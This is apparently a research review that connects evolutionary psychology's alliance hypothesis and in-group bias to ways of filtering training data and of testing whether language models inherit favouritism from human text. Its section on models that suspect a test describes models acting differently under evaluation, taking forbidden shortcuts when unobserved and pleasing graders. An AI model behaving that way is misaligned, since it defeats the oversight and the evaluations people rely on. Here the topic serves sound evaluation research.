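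Other researchers found weaker evidence for the effect. David Johnson and Joseph Cesario reported in 2013 that they failed to replicate it with 175 people, although the trend was in the predicted direction. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, registered their plan in advance and tested 463 Americans online. Adding shirt colours reduced sorting by race from 0.53 to 0.40. The reduction was statistically significant, but its effect size was 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments. Their Bayes factor was 1.82, which means the data were only 1.82 times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not.

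The design had a more basic problem, which *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct...* (Pietraszewski, 2021) pointed out twenty years later. Nobody had measured how much people sorted by race when there were no teams, so the results couldn't show whether alliances had reduced it. Both versions had racially mixed teams that students could identify, and only the shirts differed. An exact replication would have had the same problem. The original numbers are also doubtful, because *Correcting for base rates in multidimensional “Who said what?” experiments* (Bor, 2018) showed that the usual way of adjusting the error counts gives biased estimates.

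Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. In the baseline condition, the same speakers wore the same coloured shirts and talked about conflicts but did not belong to teams. Adding teams reduced sorting by race by about a third, while sorting by sex changed little. In another condition, the coloured shirts stayed visible during the memory test, and sorting by race disappeared. Students in that condition could match a partisan sentence to a shirt without remembering the speaker, so that result probably exaggerates the effect.

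| Experiment | Condition | Sorting by race (r) | Sorting by sex (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzban and colleagues | Teams, identical shirts | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| | Teams, team colours | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Voorspoels and colleagues | Teams, identical shirts | 0.53 | not tested |
| | Teams, team colours | 0.40 | not tested |
| Pietraszewski | No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| | Soccer teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| | Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
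| | Basketball teams, colours visible during recall | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that conflict was unnecessary. When they replaced the rival teams with volunteers from two charities chatting on a bus, sorting by race still fell, but sorting by sex did not. Pietraszewski (2022), in *A (failed) attempt to falsify the alliance hypothesis of racial categorization*, tested whether any competing category would displace race. Sorting by race did not fall when the category was relevant to the conversation but was not an alliance.

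The alliance hypothesis has therefore passed several tests that it could have failed. Most of the support comes from experiments that its proponents or their collaborators ran on students at one Californian university. The experiments measured mistakes in memory, not favouritism or hostility. They are better evidence that people use race as a cue to alliances than that people evolved to track alliances. Someone who grew up where race predicts who sides with whom might show the same pattern through a general ability to learn which features predict behaviour, without any adaptation for tracking alliances.

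### Objections and replies

The best-known objection predates modern evolutionary psychology. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused biologists of accepting adaptive explanations because they were plausible, without saying what evidence would count against them or considering alternatives. Gould called such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features.

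Costello and colleagues reply with examples of hypotheses that researchers in the field have tested and rejected. One was that genes for male homosexuality persisted because gay men helped their relatives have more children. By Hamilton's condition, gay men would have to be unusually devoted to their relatives to make up for the children they did not have, and researchers can look for that devotion. Another rejected hypothesis was that women's preferences in men shift around ovulation.

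These examples show that some of the field's hypotheses are testable, but not that most of the surviving ones are true. The psychologist David Moore made a similar point in a commentary, and Costello and colleagues agreed in *Beyond falsifiability* (2026) that falsifiability is necessary but not sufficient for a good theory. A vague hypothesis can also survive because its proponents can reinterpret it whenever a test goes badly. Costello and colleagues therefore require a hypothesis to yield a prediction that researchers could realistically find to be false.

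Evolutionary psychologists usually test their hypotheses with ordinary psychological methods, such as asking people what they look for in a partner. Buller objects that the answers may show what people prefer, but not that selection produced the preference. He also thinks the field neglects rival explanations. For example, data that seem to show women preferring high-status men might instead reflect a tendency of people at every social level to choose partners of similar status.

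The philosopher Edouard Machery and the anthropologist Clark Barrett reply that Buller is attacking a school that does not exist, because researchers throughout the evolutionary study of behaviour use the methods he attributes to it. Their reply does not answer the complaint about rival explanations. Testing those explanations directly, as Pietraszewski did in 2022, answers it better.

Subrena Smith, another philosopher, argues that the whole project is impossible. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) she describes the *matching problem*. To explain a present-day disposition as an adaptation, researchers must show that it has the same function as some ancestral mechanism, descends from that mechanism and has kept the function because of that descent. Resemblance is not enough, because similar experiences could have produced both a modern fan's loyalty to a team and a forager's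 loyalty to a band without any specific inherited mechanism. In a summary for a wider audience, ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), she adds that biologists usually settle such questions with experiments, fossils or comparisons between species, which are rarely available for the human mind.

Hagen notes that Smith accepts the eye-blink reflex as an adaptation, partly because so many other animals have it. If comparison between species can solve the matching problem for that reflex, it can do so for other mental traits. Hagen also argues that scientists choose the best available explanation and don't need direct evidence for every part of it. This is a good reply to the claim that evolutionary psychology is impossible in principle, but many individual hypotheses remain poorly supported, especially those about uniquely human traits. Hagen himself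 says that the field probably makes too little use of comparisons with other species.

Smith also points out that the evidence doesn't show whether avoiding predators was one problem for our ancestors or a dozen smaller ones. This makes it hard to list dispositions. Status seeking, for example, could be one disposition or several that share a name. If it is several, a developer who removed one might leave the others in place.

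Evolutionary psychologists want to describe all humans, yet much of their evidence comes from a few rich societies. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan criticised this reliance across the behavioural sciences and argued that people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are often unusual. Some evolutionary psychologists have responded with surveys in many countries. These can show that a trait thought to be universal is not, though even a consistent result could reflect shared learning. The race experiments on American students cannot test the alliance hypothesis's implication that people who grew up where race did not predict alliances should barely sort others by race.

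Failed replications are a problem throughout psychology, and they count against particular findings. Even a successful replication may not help much if the original experiment tested the wrong thing, as the case of race shows. A developer would do better to check the evidence for each disposition than to accept or reject evolutionary psychology as a whole.

### What a data filter needs

Developers can filter training data without settling any of these disputes. Typically, people or a language model label a sample of passages, a classifier learns from those labels to score the rest, and developers remove or alter whatever scores above a threshold. The classifier works from the text, and when a Harbour supporter writes that Vale fans are all cheats, the sentence is the same whether the writer's bias is an adaptation, a by-product or something learned from an older brother. Labellers do need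 a description of the unwanted behaviour that they can apply consistently.

Personality research provides such descriptions without making any claim about evolution. One well-known set is the *Dark Triad*, three overlapping traits that the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named in 2002. Narcissism combines a sense of superiority with a craving for admiration, Machiavellianism is cynical and calculated manipulation, and psychopathy is callousness with little remorse or self-control. Psychologists measure these traits by asking people how much they agree with statements on topics such as flattery or revenge. A developer could turn these statements into labelling instructions that cover much of Dearnaley's list, including deceit and the pursuit of power.

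The Dark Triad would be less useful for identifying in-group bias. Personality questionnaires measure how people differ, so they tend to miss what almost everybody does. A modest and honest Harbour supporter may still excuse fouls by Harbour players, and a labeller looking for narcissists and manipulators would let his comments through. The same problem applies to coalitional aggression, because people who are gentle on their own may join in when their group attacks another. Evolutionary psychologists mostly study what people have in common and are more likely to put such traits on a list. But social psychologists also study group favouritism, often without mentioning evolution, so a developer could add it on their evidence alone.

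The evolutionary account could be more useful for suggesting which behaviours occur together and what triggers them. A developer who wants a model to treat people of all races equally might remove racist text from its training data. But if the alliance hypothesis is right about people, and models learn the same pattern from human writing, the remaining text about quarrels between fans, parties and neighbourhoods could still teach the model to favour its own side. Racial bias might then reappear in conversations where the sides divide by race. The developer would need to look for text about loyalty and betrayal as well as race, and to test the model on conversations that set two groups against each other.

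Evolutionary psychology's hypotheses are about people, so applying them to models requires separate evidence. A developer could also look for clusters and cues in the text without a theory of their origin. To test whether the evolutionary account helps, a developer could train one model on data filtered with an ordinary list of harmful traits and another on data filtered with the evolutionary list, removing the same amount of text from each dataset. If the second model showed no less bias than the first in situations that neither filter's designers had seen, the evolutionary list would have added nothing.

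If in-group bias turned out to be learned rather than evolved, the filter would work just as well, because its labels describe behaviour. An error about which cues trigger the bias would do more damage. A developer who wrongly believed that racial bias depends on alliances might delete much sports and political writing, which would remove useful knowledge and leave the bias untouched. The same error could make the test misleading, since a model that behaved well whenever two teams appeared might still discriminate in response to the real trigger, such as a name or an accent.

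## How to tell whether a model inherited a disposition from human text

Suppose a company with offices in Leeds and Bristol uses an AI assistant to recommend staff for bonuses. The assistant's instructions mention that it belongs to the Leeds office, and it recommends Leeds staff more often than Bristol staff with equally good records. This looks like in-group bias, but the resemblance doesn't show that the assistant learned it from human writing. A developer who filtered the training text on that assumption might be addressing the wrong cause.

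To count as an inherited disposition, a tendency must be stable across wording, stakes and setting. If an assistant for the Leeds office favours Leeds when it recommends bonuses, it should also favour Leeds when it draws up a holiday rota, when somebody rephrases the request and when favouring Leeds has drawbacks. The assistant may still need a cue to show the tendency, such as an instruction that names its office.

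The tendency must also be part of how the assistant behaves by default. A test for favouritism can tell the assistant that it belongs to the Leeds office, which is only a cue. But if the test tells it to play a manager who is fiercely loyal to Leeds, any favouritism shows only that the model can follow the instruction.

Finally, human text must have caused the tendency. This is the hardest condition to establish, because experimenters can observe a finished model's behavior but not which training documents produced it.

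### Recall of a famous experiment

Psychologists have studied favouritism since the 1970s with the minimal group experiment, in which they give people arbitrary group labels and ask them to divide money or points between the groups. People typically give more to their own group. Textbooks describe this result, so it is presumably in the training data of every large model. A model that favours its own side in a points game between a Blue team and a Gold team may only be reproducing the textbook result.

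Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to an experiment on the *naming game*. The experimenters repeatedly paired AI agents at random and had each choose a name from the same list. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The whole population settled on one name without any central direction.

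Barrie and Törnberg suspected that the agents were drawing on research about such games in their training data, which is known as *data leakage*. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the game resembled, what the best move was after a match and how play would end. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and gave the right move, but they were less reliable at predicting the ending.

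Barrie and Törnberg conclude that spontaneous agreement and recall are observationally equivalent. If so, watching the agents agree gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. They consider the problem intractable unless researchers strictly control the training data.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the naming-game experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They found that every model they questioned treated the game as having only two players. The models recommended keeping the first name that worked. If the agents had done that, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed. Recall of training data also does not easily explain how a small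 group of agents committed to another name could overturn an established one.

The reply is convincing for the naming game, because no textbook gives the winning name. It is less convincing for in-group bias, because textbooks report the result of the minimal group experiment. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. When they informally asked models about their choices in that game, most models cited the existing literature.

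A model that favours the Blue team because it recalls the experiment from textbooks meets the causal condition, since textbooks are human text. It fails the stability condition, because the favouritism should disappear when the task no longer resembles the experiment. Researchers can test for this by hiding the same choice in ordinary work, such as the bonus recommendations, and by asking separate copies of the model what the task is for.

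In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulations of social behaviour and asked them to identify each simulation's purpose. The models were correct in 65.2% of cases. Older models had averaged 50.8% in a pilot that covered only 39 papers.

Zhou and colleagues also showed that making an experiment harder to recognise can change its result. They repeated a study of whether agents follow the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt listed everyone's friends and enemies, 60.7% of the three-way relationships fitted the theory behind the rule, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the conflict and kept both friends. The second version also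 gave agents more varied personalities, which accounted for part of the fall. Still, someone who ran only the original version might have concluded that models readily take sides.

### Instructions, examples and wording

Zhou and colleagues checked all 576 studies against six principles. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and keep memories. Their instructions should not push them towards the result, and they should not be able to tell what the experiment is about. Researchers should also compare the outcome with data on real people, not just with a simplified theory. In the September 2026 version of the audit, 91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle (90% in an earlier version), and only 14 studies satisfied all six.

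This doesn't mean that 91.1% of the findings are wrong, because some of the principles matter mainly for claims about human society. A researcher who wants to know whether one assistant favours its own side does not need a simulated crowd with varied personalities. But the principles on steering and recognition matter a great deal for testing whether a disposition was inherited, and only 46.7% of the studies satisfied the first and 37.7% the second. AI models judged which studies met the steering principle, and they agreed only moderately with human judges.

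Some of the steering was blatant. In one study of how fake news spreads, researchers told the agents that people often show confirmation bias and instructed them to do the same. When Zhou and colleagues deleted this instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. Researchers can test for role-play in the same way, by removing the request to be loyal. If the assistant then stops favouring Leeds, its loyalty came from the role.

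An assistant may also copy what it sees in the conversation. If its files show Leeds managers repeatedly rewarding Leeds staff, it may continue the pattern, much as a base model continues a document. Researchers can test for this by writing a history in which Leeds managers favour Bristol instead. An assistant that copies will start to favour Bristol too, while one with its own preference for Leeds should resist. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, used scripted histories like this, with controls for wording, cost and the recognition of individuals, and concluded that the agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed.

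Smaller details of a prompt can produce favouritism as well. A model may pick whichever option comes first, or give everything to one side because it loses nothing by giving. Researchers can shuffle the options, swap the names of the groups, rephrase the request and make giving involve a loss. According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), few simulation studies test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the wording, the agents' memory or the rules of interaction. Some results do survive such checks. Zhou and colleagues also redesigned a study of how social networks grow, and a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest.

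### What models report about themselves

It is quicker to ask a model whether it favours its own side than to test it, but the answer may only be flattering. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared reports with choices for altruism, which is not one of the three dispositions but raises the same problem. In this experiment, 24 models rated themselves on 15 statements using a seven-point scale. They also chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Andric defines a calibration gap,

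CG = S − B

where S is the self-rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100%, and B is the percentage of generous choices. On average S was 77.5% and B was 65.6%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, at 33 points, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose generously slightly more often than its self-rating suggested.

The 12 points should not be taken literally. The average self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 rescales to 77.5%, but it is not a prediction that a model will make the generous choice 77.5% of the time. The prompts also asked models to advise a friend, so the choices concerned someone else's generosity. The choices depended heavily on the options offered. In a pilot that included a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

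Self-ratings poorly predicted which models would choose generously. The correlation was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), so 24 models were too few to establish any relationship. A developer who picked the model with the best self-rating could easily miss the most generous one.

All 24 models associated words such as "kind" with concern for others, but the strength of this association did not significantly predict their choices either. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a similar gap in social simulations, where models with accurate knowledge of human behaviour still fail to reproduce the effects found in experiments on people. A model that can explain in-group bias well may therefore have more or less of it than people do.

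### Whose dispositions the text contains

Evolutionary psychologists usually look for motives that all people share, but the people who wrote the training text are not a representative sample of humanity. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, trust and politics, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured how closely GPT's answers matched those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

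They also had a measure of cultural distance from the United States for 49 of these nations. The greater the distance, the less GPT resembled the people who lived there (r = −0.70). Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² = 0.49). GPT most resembled people in the United States and Uruguay, and least resembled people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

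GPT also grouped words as Westerners tend to. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", Westerners are more likely to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while people in many other societies are more likely to pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair.

These results limit what we can learn about human nature from models. If a model trained mostly on Western text favours its own group, the cause could be a universal disposition or a Western habit. The results are still compatible with universal motives, because evolutionary psychologists don't expect people everywhere to agree about religion or politics, and a shared mechanism can produce different behaviour in different surroundings.

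A trait's absence would not prove much either. Atari and colleagues note that people in Western, educated and rich societies tend to be less loyal to their local groups and more trusting of strangers. Text from these societies may therefore contain less in-group bias than text from elsewhere, and a developer who tested a model only in English might miss bias that appears in Urdu or Amharic. A better test of universality would be to train separate models on text from different societies and see whether the trait appears in all of them.

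The skew might not come entirely from the training text. Atari and colleagues think the text is the most likely source, but they point out that developers also train models to avoid harmful answers, and societies disagree about what is harmful. They tested only GPT models, and GPT-4 was the newest version then, so the skew in current models could be larger or smaller.

### Models that suspect a test

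A model may pick up on signs of a test and behave differently, even if it doesn't recognise the particular experiment. Developers can also watch what a model does in real use, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

A simple calculation shows how much a model's suspicion could distort a test. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of the test cases, and shows favouritism at the rate *s* when it suspects one and *u* when it does not, then testers will observe the rate

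F = a·s + (1 − a)·u

A model might suspect a test in 95% of test cases (*a* = 0.95), never show favouritism when it suspects one, and show it half the time otherwise. Testers would see favouritism in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases and might dismiss it as noise, while users whose requests raised no suspicion would get it half the time.

This is close to the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as usual. Anthropic's audits linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

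*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured a change in cheating. It did not test group loyalty or status seeking. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

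Suspicion that it is being tested could also make a model look more biased than it is. The obvious answer in what looks like a safety test is to treat both groups fairly, but the expected result in what looks like a minimal group experiment is favouritism. The same model might therefore hide a real bias in the first test and display a bias it does not have in the second.

Researchers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always do so. Making tests more realistic is a partial remedy. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a research assistant in an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. The models they tested could distinguish the simulations from real use only about as well as chance, but they were older than Mythos 5.2.

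### Finding the cause

Even if the assistant's favouritism survives all these tests, it might not come from human text. It could be a means to a goal, for example if the Leeds office decides how much computing time the assistant gets. Researchers can test this by giving Bristol control of the computing time. An assistant that favours Leeds for strategic reasons should start favouring Bristol, while one with in-group bias should be less likely to switch.

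Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out. It may have rewarded the assistant for siding with whoever employs it, and researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that such training can teach models to please their grader. Comparing the assistant with its base model helps. If the base model already favours whichever group the prompt puts it in, reinforcement learning can't be the whole cause. If the favouritism appears only after post-training, reinforcement learning might have created it or brought out a partisan character the model learned from text. Even favouritism in a base model may not have a human source, because recent web text includes a lot of AI writing.

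The strongest design is to train models that differ only in the text at issue. Researchers start two models with the same architecture and the same random parameters, and give them the same amount of text. One dataset contains partisan quarrels, and the other has neutral writing on the same subjects in their place. Both models then go through identical post-training and take the same disguised tests. If F is how much a model favours its own group, the effect of the quarrels is

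D = F(with quarrels) − F(without quarrels)

Training runs differ by chance, so the researchers need several pairs of models. If D is reliably above zero, the quarrels caused at least part of the favouritism. If reinforcement learning or strategic reasoning had produced all of it independently of the quarrels, both models in a pair would show it equally and D would be near zero. Even if D is near zero, human text could still have caused some of the favouritism, because the supposedly neutral writing could contain a mild form of it.

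A third model could test for recall. Its training data would keep the quarrels but leave out every description of a minimal group experiment. If this model showed no favouritism, any favouritism in the earlier models probably came from the textbooks.

This design gives researchers the control over training data that Barrie and Törnberg think is necessary. The main obstacle is cost, since pretraining one of the largest models is too expensive to repeat for every trait. Researchers can use smaller models, as Tice and colleagues did in a controlled study of text about AI systems, but small models may not acquire the same dispositions as large ones. Cheaper tests on finished models can help researchers decide which traits justify the expense.

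| Test | Explanation it can exclude | Result that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the choice in ordinary work | Recall of a famous experiment | Favouritism persists |
| Remove the assigned role | Role-play | Favouritism persists |
| Reverse the history in the conversation | Copying the context | The model still favours its own group |
| Reword the prompt, reorder the options, add a cost | Artefact of the prompt | Favouritism stays about the same size |
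| Compare self-reports with choices | Flattering self-description | Choices match the self-reports |
| Give the other group control of resources | Means to a goal | The model still favours its own group |
| Compare the assistant with its base model | Reinforcement learning as the whole cause | The base model already shows favouritism |
| Train models that differ only in the text at issue | Any explanation in which that text plays no part | Favouritism is reliably stronger in models trained on the text |

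## In-group bias

In-group bias can take two forms. *In-group favouritism* means treating members of one's own group better than a person whose group is unknown. *Out-group hostility* means treating members of another group worse than that person. If T stands for how well someone fares, then:

favouritism = T(own group) − T(unknown group)

hostility = T(unknown group) − T(other group)

Most tests of in-group bias in language models measure only the gap in how a model treats two groups, so they can't distinguish favouritism from hostility. For example, an assistant working for a company's Leeds office could favour Leeds staff by adding £200 to their usual bonus, or show hostility to Bristol staff by taking £200 off theirs. The gap between the offices is £200 in both cases.

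### Minimal groups of people

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments on boys aged 14 and 15 at a school in Bristol. In one experiment, the researchers grouped the boys at random, but the boys thought the groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then awarded points worth small sums of money to pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, the first column gave 7 points to a boy in his own group and 1 to a boy in the other, the middle column gave them 13 each, and the last gave them 19 and 25 respectively. The last column paid his own group the most, but the boys tended to give up some of that money to put their own group further ahead of the other.

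*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 212 results, covering both real and arbitrary groups. People cooperated more with their own group by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32), a small to medium effect. The difference came more from favouritism towards the in-group than from hostility towards the out-group.

Researchers disagree about the cause. On the alliance hypothesis, even an arbitrary label can trigger the mechanism for tracking alliances. A rival explanation is that people expect repayment. Each boy in Bristol took home what the others had awarded him, so he may have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him. In the 1990s Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues paid everyone a fixed sum instead, and the favouritism disappeared. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.42 when people's payoffs depended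 on one another and 0.19 when they did not, so the expectation of repayment seems to explain much of the bias but perhaps not all of it. This expectation could itself be an adaptation, or people could learn it. Tajfel first proposed that the boys had learned a social norm of siding with one's group.

These explanations predict that in-group bias depends on different conditions. A group label alone should be enough to trigger an alliance mechanism, whereas someone who expects repayment needs a reason to think the favour will be returned. People should drop a learned norm when everyone nearby follows a different one. Experiments on language models have varied all of these conditions.

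### Completing "We are" and "They are"

In the first large test, models only had to finish sentences. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) collected at least 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each of 77 models, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. A separate program rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. All the models are now far behind the leading systems, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

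The researchers compared the two kinds of sentence with an odds ratio. If p is the share of sentences that are positive, then:

odds ratio = [p(we) / (1 − p(we))] / [p(they) / (1 − p(they))]

For the 56 models that could simply continue the opening words "We are" or "They are", the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" (an odds ratio of 1.93). For example, if 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of its "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". All but four of the models showed the first pattern, and all but six showed the second. Hu and colleagues call these patterns ingroup solidarity and outgroup hostility, but both compare "we" with "they", without a neutral baseline.

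Human writing has the same bias. In four collections of web text that developers use for pretraining, "We are" sentences had 68% higher odds of being positive, and "They are" sentences had 70% higher odds of being negative. Of the 56 models, 44 were statistically indistinguishable from the human average on the first measure and 42 on the second. We would expect this if the models had learned the bias from the text. Hu and colleagues tested that more directly in a second study by changing the text used for fine-tuning.

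The sentences are weak evidence of group loyalty, though. One of GPT-2's positive examples describes "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level". This sounds like a company's web page, which would rarely begin with "They are". A base model that continues "We are" with an advertisement has learned who tends to write those words, which doesn't require it to have a group of its own to favour.

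Post-training seemed to reduce in-group bias. Models that had learned to follow instructions mostly had odds ratios below 2. Compared with their base models, such models showed significantly less hostility but not significantly less solidarity. Preference tuning was associated with reductions in both. However, the preference-tuned models needed a different prompt, which included a random passage from the web, and the few models that could answer both prompts gave mixed results. Google's text-bison showed more hostility and solidarity with the prompt that included the passage, while another model showed less of both. Some of the apparent benefit of preference tuning may therefore come from the prompt.

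In their third study, Hu and colleagues analyzed 25,395 sentences from two public collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. The chatbots' "We are" sentences had 80% higher odds of being positive, and their "They are" sentences had 57% higher odds of being negative. The users' figures were 86% and 158%, so the users were more negative about "them" than the chatbots were. The pattern therefore occurs outside the laboratory, but the study doesn't show whose group the chatbots were favoring. A chatbot that drafts a shop's apology or a charity's appeal, for example, writes "we" on behalf of the user.

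Later work suggests that instruction tuning can reduce one form of bias more than the other. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found similar asymmetries in Chinese. Instruction tuning often narrowed the difference in sentiment, but differences in toxicity were more persistent. A developer who checked only sentiment could conclude too early that the problem was solved.

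*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) scored five models separately for favouritism and hostility, each from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 had the most favouritism (84.8) and the least hostility (45.2), while Llama 3.1 had the least favouritism (53.1) and the most hostility (63.6). The scores can rank the models, but it is not clear what score an unbiased model would get. GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, and its scores differed from those of human raters by an average of 12.6 points.

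The same researchers found that OLMoE, a small open model, scored much lower, at 20.0 for favouritism and 12.7 for hostility. They attribute this to the lack of social media in its training data. The explanation is plausible, but OLMoE also differs from the other models in size, design and post-training, and its data included a large general web corpus.

### Models that play a character

Prama and colleagues also told the models to consider themselves conservatives or liberals. GPT-4.1's hostility score rose from 45.2 to 87.2 when it was told to be a conservative and to 68.6 when it was told to be a liberal. Because this is role-play, the increase shows that the model can express partisan hostility, not that it tends to.

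Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested whether models playing characters put loyalty ahead of facts. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B detailed personas and had each agent answer a question alone. The agent then saw the answers of two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, and answered again. In the main test both of the others were wrong, in different ways. Counting only agents that had been right at first, the researchers calculated:

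tribe coefficient = P(adopts the similar agent's error) − P(adopts the dissimilar agent's error)

The coefficient was positive on all seven sets of questions, and it grew as the difference in similarity grew. It fell close to zero when the researchers removed the descriptions of the other agents. In a further test where one of the two other agents was right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar agent. So the effect is real and could spread errors among agents with assigned personalities. But the agents were playing roles, and resembling another agent is not the same as belonging to its group. Of the three remedies the researchers tried, a prompt telling agents to judge arguments only on their logic reduced the effect most.

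Base models can play such parts with some accuracy. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave base models long life stories and had them play the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to split some money with another. In an earlier experiment on people, Democrats gave $0.66 more to a fellow Democrat than to a Republican, and Republicans favoured their own side by $0.65. The base model Qwen-2.5 72B produced gaps of $0.72 and $0.73. Players in this game keep whatever they don't give away, so human text can teach a model to simulate favouritism even when it costs the player money.

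Moon and colleagues think that instruction tuning weakens or removes negative human traits, which makes tuned models worse at simulating people. Developers may see the same change as an improvement. Several experiments have addressed the separate question of whether a tuned model favours its own group when it isn't simulating anyone.

### Labels without a character

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated Tajfel's experiment with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing from a table with 2 rows and 13 columns, where a gain for one meant a loss for the other. The researchers compared choices when the two recipients were from different groups with choices when both were from the same group. They used three kinds of table, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group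 gained. The agents tended to favour their own group with all three.

When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the bias disappeared. The agents chose columns near the middle, and their choices no longer differed significantly from those between two members of the same group. This restraint depends on the agent's beliefs, because the bias could return when an agent was unsure whether the others were really human.

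Wang and colleagues suggest that models absorbed the bias from human writing and that a learned norm of treating humans well holds it back. Their results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test where either tendency came from. It also used the same kind of table as Tajfel's, so the models' recall of textbook accounts of his work could explain the first result, and their suspicion that they were in a safety test could explain the second.

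In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026), twenty agents labelled Kappa or Tilon interacted for 500 turns through actions such as complimenting, cooperating, criticising and gossiping. A program updated the trust between them after each action. All six open models tested favoured their own group when the labels were visible, and none did when the labels were hidden. With visible labels, final trust in an agent's own group was 0.014 to 0.100 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative actions did not become more common, so counting insults would not have revealed the bias. The agents mostly differed in whom they were kind to, which looks more like favouritism than hostility.

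Lee's design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the agents' current trust scores, which they could see on every turn. An agent that had received a few compliments from other Kappas would trust them more, and might then be kinder to them because of the score rather than the label.

### Favouritism when giving has a cost

Chen designed an experiment to separate them. Chen gave eight copies of a model names such as A1 and randomly assigned each copy to one of two groups, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log recorded what each agent gave, what it received, and from whom. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions, with the log either included in its prompt or left out, and the group labels either visible or hidden. Chen ran the main tests on fifteen OpenAI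 models and repeated six of those tests on three Claude models, using about 4,400 groups of agents and 3.3 million model calls in total.

Favouritism, F, is the number of points an agent gives the candidate from its own group minus the number it gives the other candidate. It can range from −10 to 10. Chen calculated two effects from it:

label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

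history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history)

In the costless version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points. Chen knew of no published one-off minimal group study of language models that had used any other version. In the costly version, the agent could keep points for itself. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the costless version, with a median of about 6. The median fell to about 2 in the costly version.

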